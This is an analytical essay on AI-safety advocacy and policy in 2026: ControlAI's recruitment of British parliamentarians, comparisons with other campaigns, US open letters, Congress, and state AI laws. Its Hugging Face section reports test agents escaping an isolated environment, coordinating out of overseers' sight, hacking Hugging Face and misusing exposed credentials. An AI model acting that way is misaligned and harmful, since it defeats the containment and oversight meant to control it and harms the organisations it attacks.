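The evaluators belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and trains volunteers in its method. Some ControlAI staff founded the group and are members. ControlAI could also comment on the draft, and its staff supplied some of the data. The evaluators call this "an obvious potential conflict of interest" and invite criticism. They conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to try to prevent extinction from AI. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but several of their choices about what to count favour ControlAI.

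Their main figure is that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year (125 over 16 months). This includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Counting only the 93 at Westminster gives about 70 a year, or 23 for each member of staff instead of 31. The lower figure is slightly unfair to ControlAI because the same staff also recruited the other 32.

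The same problem affects the claim that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster chambers alone. The 93 signatories who sit in those chambers make up about 6.6 per cent of that total. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after the count, so some of the other 32 signatories may have left office almost immediately.

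About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when it met them signed afterwards. This rate excludes those who signed without a meeting. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced politician, they would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unaccounted for. Some people signed by email or before the meeting began, and some meetings may have included several politicians. Still, perhaps a third of the signatories did not need a briefing to persuade them, which suggests that many were already sympathetic or saw little risk in signing.

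ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators credit with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two briefings. If each email took one to two minutes, the senders spent 17 to 67 hours per signature. Three full-time staff working for 16 months spent about 60 hours on each of the 125 signatures, although that time also went into the debates and the amendment. Briefings therefore produce far more signatures per contact than emails do, but they may not produce more per hour.

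Few signatories later did anything more demanding. The evaluators count 20 public statements about extinction risk that followed from briefings. Twelve MPs, including Sobel, signed the amendment. If all 12 had also signed ControlAI's statement, they were about a quarter of its supporters in the Commons.

### The comparison with other campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table covers the six that mainly recruited national lawmakers and uses the evaluators' estimates of signatories, duration and staff who worked on Parliament. Of the other two, Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months.

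| Campaign | Lawmakers | Duration | Per year | Staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
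| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Results UK, for international development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |

ControlAI was fast by any of these standards, especially for a new group, but the People's Pledge and the Big Ask were both faster when only Westminster is counted. The evaluators also say that ControlAI's direct briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's approach, which relies on pressure from constituents. However, Zero Hour's rate ranges from 22 to 45, depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament, so ControlAI's rate could be higher or lower.

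Older campaigns have lower yearly signing rates partly because the most willing lawmakers sign first. ControlAI may be running out of such lawmakers. Near the end of July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put ControlAI's support at more than 125 lawmakers. At the earlier pace, more than 20 others would have signed since May. But the 125 figure may have been out of date.

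The requests also differed in how demanding they were. Results UK's total counts members of the cross-party parliamentary groups it runs, and joining one commits a lawmaker to very little. The evaluators rate ControlAI's statement as more demanding than most requests. That rating is fair for an opposition politician who wants to avoid sounding alarmist, but the statement is less demanding for Labour MPs, given their party's manifesto promise.

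According to the evaluators, ControlAI started without any of the six advantages they looked for, such as insider founders or existing public support, but it did have some help. Britain had hosted an AI safety summit in 2023, where governments signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and the governing party had promised binding rules. The evaluators count similar groundwork on climate change as an advantage for Zero Hour. They are right, though, that the extinction argument was new to legislators. Ted Lieu was the only legislator they found anywhere who had already signed a statement about it.

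All eight were well-known campaigns with some success, as the evaluators acknowledge. The comparison sets a high standard for speed but leaves out campaigns that collected many signatures and then disappeared. Without those, nobody can estimate how much a signature improves the chance of a law. Zero Hour gives some indication, since its bill has not become law despite the support of 192 MPs, about four times as many as ControlAI had in May.

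Support can also shrink at elections. The Conservative Environment Network's group of MPs fell from more than 130 to 49 at the 2024 election. ControlAI's Westminster supporters have not yet faced a general election since backing its campaign.

### The Big Ask

Of the campaigns compared here, only the Big Ask won the law it asked for. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke to call for binding national limits on emissions, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. In all, 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion that Parliament rarely debates.

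Eighteen months after the launch, the government included a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech. It became law in November 2008.

The evaluators compared ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months with the Big Ask's progress at 18 months. But at 18 months the Big Ask had a government bill. ControlAI's campaign reached 18 months in June 2026, when the Commons passed the cyber bill without Sobel's amendment. A new session of Parliament had opened the previous month, and the general AI law that many expected from Labour had still not appeared.

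Signing an early day motion commits an MP to almost nothing, yet the Big Ask succeeded with this method. One explanation is that ministers learn more from a weak commitment by most of the Commons than from a stronger one by 7 per cent of it, roughly ControlAI's share. Letters from constituents probably mattered too, because they gave MPs a reason to care whether ministers acted. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, and the government might have legislated on climate change anyway.

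ControlAI is trying to build similar public support. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British, so it has at least 50,000 British subscribers. Its 10,000 emails amount to at most one for every five of these subscribers.

### Who else was talking to ministers

The evaluators also went through ministers' published diaries and the register of consultant lobbyists for October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held 314 of the 530, nearly five a week.

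They calculate that industry voices outnumbered others at that department by 8.7 to 1. This ratio implies 36 meetings with everyone else, but elsewhere they give the number as 28, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. On either figure, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had more meetings with the department's ministers (37) than everyone outside industry combined.

The figures of 530 and one are not directly comparable, as the evaluators acknowledge. Companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. Ministers' diaries don't include ControlAI's 160 meetings, or companies' meetings with MPs, which nobody has to publish. Ministers also meet AI companies for many reasons, such as agreeing an investment, so many of these meetings may have had nothing to do with safety rules.

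The count is still useful because ministers decide whether the government backs a bill. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had met almost no ministers, though it had met many people who could ask them to act.

### The Hugging Face hack

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of an environment that OpenAI used to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate through a message board. Over several days they exchanged 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

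Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The agents were outside their test area for a week before OpenAI realised, and by then the FBI had a report of the incident, according to Ahmed.

OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed passwords or similar credentials on other services. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading developer, to check its own tests. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet.

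The hack gave British campaigners a real example to support an argument they had been making for months. Sobel cited it when he asked the Lords to take up his amendment. It may not have been the best example, because the models were being tested and his amendment covered only systems already in wide use. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed giving legal powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

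On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would write the detailed rules later, after consulting industry.

Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the proposed law as much broader. She writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer might fall under the law if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith objects that ministers introduced the powers so late that Parliament would have only about one day to examine them.

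These powers come closest to the "binding regulation" in ControlAI's statement, but they cover companies because their models support essential services, not because the models are powerful.

### Burnham's statements

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he became prime minister in July. This may make his later change look larger than it was, since his AI minister was attending Cabinet by the end of that month. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that the appointment was significant. Her definition of success included major investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

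In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. At his party's conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and to develop a global code.

On 30 November he went much further. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that people might not be able to control the result. He called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards:

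- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The recent Budget had already put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protection for public services.

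| What ControlAI and its supporters asked for | The government's position by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Proposed powers to inspect and test some AI suppliers |
| Emergency power to shut down data centres and AI systems | Refused |
| A ban on superintelligence in Britain | Refused |
| A G20 effort towards an international ban | A G20 effort towards agreed safeguards, with no ban |

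### What caused the change

Commentators mostly credited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and a recent letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Week, Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it had taken both to get Burnham "truly exercised".

The attack explains the domestic part of the announcement well. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had helped, although investigators had not finished their work. But the attack does not explain his warning about AI that improves itself, which is a different danger. It also does not explain the G20 pledge, which he made before the attack. The attacks by AI agents on government bodies in the news at the time had happened in Australia, the United States and Canada.

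The institute's letter fits the warning much better. Burnham said the institute and the heads of AI laboratories had led him to think a tipping point might be near. He had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier. His announcement used the researchers' term "recursive self-improvement" and never the campaign's term, "superintelligence". However, Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter that afternoon, so he may have already decided to act and wanted the public to see the evidence.

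The Hugging Face hack was probably the main cause of the October powers, since they deal with AI-related cyber incidents and came three months after it. Anthropic also reportedly gave its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to approved American organisations, which excluded the AI Security Institute and may have made the government want a legal right to test foreign models. The hack alone can't explain Burnham's change of tone, because his government was still refusing the shutdown powers and the ban in September.

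ControlAI's best evidence of influence is Burnham's plan for the G20. The letter of 11 September asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and by early October he had promised to put AI at its centre. But he might have done so without the letter, since a government preparing for the presidency needs themes and AI was constantly in the news. Burnham did not mention the campaign on 30 November. Miotti had good reason to credit his own organisation, but he wrote that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up" to the threat.

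The campaign's influence on Parliament is easier to show. Sobel had tabled the shutdown amendment four months before the hack made news, so MPs and peers had a proposal ready. Without ControlAI they would probably still have demanded action, as the Labour MP Darren Jones did in his own open letter, but they might not have asked for a ban.

Government papers and ministers' diaries would help to separate these causes. The papers could show when officials began drafting the October powers. If they started before July, the Hugging Face hack did not prompt them. The papers could also show whether Burnham asked for the institute's letter before or after the attack on the pensions department. Officials can often withhold such papers while a policy is still developing, so they may not appear for years. Ministers' diaries for the second half of 2026 should come out sooner, and would show whether ControlAI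 had begun to meet the decision-makers.

ControlAI could already provide some evidence, because it knows when it briefed each parliamentarian. It could check whether those it briefed before July were more likely to speak about AI or sign the September letter than similar colleagues it had not yet reached. The two groups would still differ somewhat because the briefings were not randomly timed, but the comparison would be better evidence than a total.

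Other governments' positions could also help show whether the campaign influenced Burnham. All of them saw the same news from OpenAI and Anthropic, but ControlAI has concentrated its briefings in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. Australia is a useful comparison because an OpenAI agent hacked a public health body there. If Australia and other countries that ControlAI has not briefed want the same safeguards as Burnham at the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester, events were probably enough to persuade him. If Britain and Canada go clearly further than the rest, that would be stronger evidence of the campaign's influence, although both governments also have unusually prominent AI researchers advising them.

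## Public statements and contact campaigns in the United States

In Britain, MPs and peers sign ControlAI's statement. The best-known American statements on AI were signed mostly by scientists, executives and company employees, so a long list of signatures shows support outside government but doesn't mean that lawmakers will act.

### Open letters from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and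 Anthropic signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

No laboratory paused, and Congress responded with discussions. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held private "AI Insight Forums" that drew more than 60 senators and produced a framework but no law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). In 2024 a bipartisan group he had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Little came of the recommendation, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, called the nine forums "a stalling tactic". The sudden popularity of ChatGPT probably did more to prompt the forums than either letter did.

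In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued another call, this time to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It had more than 29,000 signatures at its release, according to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, and FLI now lists 134,015. The signatories include Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Miotti points to their political range, from Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

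The Center for AI Safety reported that in a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence at least until it is proven safe and controllable. It also reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a prohibition would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out the details.

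Lawmakers were slow to repeat the request. When Bernie Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, almost 11 months later, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He also went further than the signatories by proposing a permanent ban.

By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter requesting some of the missing details. In it, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and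 Meta*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

By one count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because they come from dividing the number of names on the letter's website by headcounts from LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the careful wording made such a list possible. People could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, and the text never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that mentioning security measures and oversight would reassure readers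 about a danger that neither could contain.

The clearest responses came from politicians who already agreed. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about companies "losing control" of their technology. On 3 September, the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The employees had instead asked government to act because companies couldn't.

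In early August the federal government also began voluntary security reviews of advanced models before release. Little of this can be attributed to the letter, because the Trump administration had already spent two months restricting particular models.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, one employee had more effect in Washington than 1,200 employees had achieved together. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone this decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company's value.

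Others had said much the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. (One account can produce many views, so this isn't a count of people.)

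Colleagues publicly backed Coxon, and their support may have mattered more to lawmakers than the views themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is timing. Several polls show that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", a theory by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as well as false ones. If the warning that took off did so by chance, a campaign can't plan to produce the next one.

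### September in Congress

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Greg Casar announce their ban bill; two other House members introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act, with voluntary guidelines for AI agents |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Lawmakers propose a federal AI regulator, a special session of Congress and urgent talks with China; two senators write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack |
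| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development; Sam Altman and Musk agree |
| 14 September | President Trump calls efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the ban bill |

Most of what lawmakers did on 9 September took only a letter or a press statement. Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the hack, which had been public for seven weeks. The delay suggests that Coxon's post prompted him to act, or at least to announce something already in preparation. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes an adviser who thought most politicians had never before heard from a researcher. Senators had questioned Bengio and Russell in 2023, but few of them can have received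 so many questions about AI from constituents and reporters in one week.

Ted Cruz's change of tone is better evidence that events influenced a legislator. Cruz, a Republican, had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. He now said "This is scary stuff" on television and hoped to advance a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing, which would make developers test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. The News International describes him as already a cosponsor, but the other reports describe a bill still under negotiation. Companies had also asked for help on this subject. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had warned Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design (Quiroz, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

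On 12 September, Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that companies must slow the pace of improvement. He promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That night John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called or met Klobuchar to discuss a "path forward" on legislation.

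Trump's opposition then outweighed the companies' support. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, but on 14 September he dismissed the new calls as a conspiracy, and a week later he told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News. House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested that the president meet AI company leaders instead of Congress legislating. House members were also about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

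The Republican senator John Kennedy planned to offer a kill-switch measure through a procedure that a single senator's objection could stop. Don Beyer, a Democratic leader of Congress's AI caucus, thought several bills had enough votes to pass and called the problem "very much a leadership issue". If he was right, more calls to members outside the leadership would have achieved little that week.

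When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping measures.

### What campaigners had ready

Coxon's post can't have caused the ban bill, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied on the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. House Democrats' plans for a committee on AI also came before the post. Lieu and a colleague had discussed one with their party's leader the week before Coxon resigned.

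ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. The first figure combines legislators and aides, so it doesn't show how many of the 535 members the group has met. Miotti wrote in September that ControlAI had shared a draft ban bill with offices of both parties "over the past months". The group also consulted on the Sanders–Casar bill.

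It is unclear how much of ControlAI's draft survived in the Sanders–Casar bill. Miotti describes a text that would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. The bill includes a ban, but it would also pause advanced AI development in general and create a cabinet department. ControlAI's advice may therefore have influenced the ban, while the sponsors added measures the group had not sought.

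The other proposals suggest that the group's influence was narrow. In the first days after Coxon's post, members of Congress asked for a regulator, kill switches, testing, hearings and talks with China, but reports from those days mention no new supporters of a ban apart from the bill's sponsors and their progressive allies. In Britain, more than 70 parliamentarians signed a letter backing a ban within three days of the post. ControlAI had already recruited over 90 supporters at Westminster, so its earlier briefings may have affected what lawmakers asked for once a crisis came. It may also have started collecting signatures for the letter before Coxon resigned.

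Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules on AI, judges that the hack and the resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but he offers no measurement. The order of events is consistent with his view when it comes to how many lawmakers became active, but a group with a bill ready could still have influenced what some of them proposed.

### The objection to ControlAI's role

Conservative critics saw the bill as planned, not as a reaction. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders' Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) objects that the London group ControlAI helped to shape an American bill and that the sponsors did not say so at first. It relays posts by the writer Sayer Ji, who notes that the British and American bills share a structure: a national ban, an authority to enforce it and a push for a global treaty. Ji also points out that Jaan Tallinn, who funds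 ControlAI, led an early investment round in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. He wants Sanders and Casar to say whether and when ControlAI supplied wording.

The announcement of 3 September doesn't mention the group. Sanders later said that the "most knowledgeable scientists in our country" had developed the legislation. The two bills' shared structure is weak evidence of copying, since almost any law meant to stop a technology worldwide would need those three parts, and the bills define superintelligence differently.

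The suspicion about Anthropic is less plausible. RedState argues that powerful AI lobbyists want the bill to pass. An established company could gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. That is why David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel when they asked for a coordinated slowdown. But a permanent ban would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work and probably reduce the value of Tallinn's investment. Miotti has also rejected Anthropic's proposed slowdown as inadequate.

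ControlAI describes itself as strictly non-partisan. Its leaders have also faced a different charge, that they were deceptive about their concern with extinction. Miotti replied in an online forum that he had argued for international coordination against that risk in TIME in 2023. This is a good reply about the group's aims, but it doesn't show who wrote which clause.

Cruz and Sacks also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. That doesn't fully answer the question, because he could have decided alone and still discussed the timing or publicity with others, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

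### Campaigns that reached a decision

Both sides have claimed victories in the states and in Congress. The table compares five measures and the people who pressed for and against them.

| Measure | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, safety duties and liability | Hinton, Bengio, over 100 current and former AI company employees | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress | Passed, then vetoed in September 2024 |
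| California's SB 53, published safety plans | Anthropic, safety groups | Industry trade groups | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety plans and incident reports | Safety groups, over 150 parents | Industry trade groups, an industry-funded campaign group | Signed in December 2025 after changes |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors | Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 |
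| Obernolte–Trahan bill, with a three-year limit on state laws | Companies seeking one national rulebook | Over 130 civil society groups | Not law by late November 2026 |

SB 1047 passed both chambers comfortably, so its opponents needed to persuade only Governor Gavin Newsom. Before vetoing the bill, he said publicly that he feared a chilling effect on the industry. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Lobbying may have influenced him, but he may also have believed the argument against the bill or listened to the senior Democrats who shared that view. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who asked for the veto, was calling for a federal AI regulator and kill switches by September 2026.

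Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on their recommendations. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety protocols but dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic, which had given the amended SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. Safety campaigners kept up their pressure both years, so the change in the text explains the bills' different outcomes better than any change in the amount of contact.

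New York's RAISE Act was also scaled back after it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Parents had urged her to sign it unchanged. If influence were judged only by which bills pass, the act would look like a defeat for the industry, even though the industry got the fine reduced.

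The 99–1 margin, which makes this look like the most complete victory in the table, exaggerates the opposition to a moratorium. Days earlier, Cruz had been close to a deal with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn for a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee wanted to keep its protections for musicians' voices, withdrew. Without her support the provision was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Few senators wanted to defend it at that point, so the vote doesn't show that 99 of them opposed a moratorium.

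Contact from Republican governors and attorneys general probably mattered more than letters from safety groups, because the vote depended on dissent within the majority party. Anthropic's opposition also divided the industry. Sacks resented it, and 404 Media quotes him accusing the company of an agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

Supporters of preemption failed again at the end of 2025, when they tried to add it to the defence bill. Trump then ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that combined safety rules with a limit on state laws. The campaign group Demand Progress gathered more than 130 organisations to oppose it, including the service workers' union SEIU and Common Cause. According to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption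 Bill*, the groups argued that states had deliberately kept their few AI laws consistent, so Congress had no patchwork to fix. The crowded committee schedule of an election year might have stopped the bill even without the groups' opposition.

### Whether blocking is easier than passing

In three of the five cases, the side defending existing law won. The other two ended in new laws that required less of companies than campaigners had first wanted. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but legislative procedure gives good reason to expect this pattern, because a bill fails if its supporters lose at any step.

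Opponents can also easily get too much credit when bills fail. About 88 per cent of the AI bills introduced in American states in 2025 did not become law that year, so a lobbyist who opposed a random selection of them and did nothing more would have seen nearly nine in ten fail to pass that year. To show that opposition works, researchers would have to compare similar bills that did and didn't attract it. Butler and Miller's state records suggest that lobbyists' opposition does predict failure.

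The industry doesn't always have the advantage, because it needs a new law to get preemption. Governors can also make a blocked bill easier to revive by explaining what they would accept, as Newsom did.

### Money and the November elections

Nobody can say exactly how much companies spend on AI lobbying. They report their total federal lobbying costs each quarter and list the issues they worked on, but do not divide the total among those issues. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, which also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety.

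Campaign spending is easier to trace. Leading the Future, a group that favours lighter AI regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports safety rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections, mostly in one-sided races, and that their spending sometimes cancelled out. A group can report a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

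RedState cites federal records showing that Anthropic employees gave $11,976,949 in the 2026 election cycle, up from $220,180 in the previous one. It treats this as evidence that the company bought influence over Democrats. But the donations it lists to the party's two congressional campaign committees and its House leader total about $345,000, or 3 per cent of the 2026 figure. It also says employees gave $49,000 to Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, before most of this money arrived, so the donations may reflect his views more than they influenced them.

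Analysts disagree somewhat about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' large victory in November. Wiblin ranks it as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason voters turned against the Republicans. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), published by Transformer, which covers AI politics, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well. But in a wave election, groups that backed Democrats would have done well whatever they said about AI. The Future of Life Institute titled its response "The pro-human movement is winning".

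The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, so a united party would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Wiblin names Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn as Republicans who have led on AI. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican House members, which he thinks would require another event at least as shocking as the hack or the resignation. Until then, he suggests adding AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of preemption tried that in 2025 and failed.
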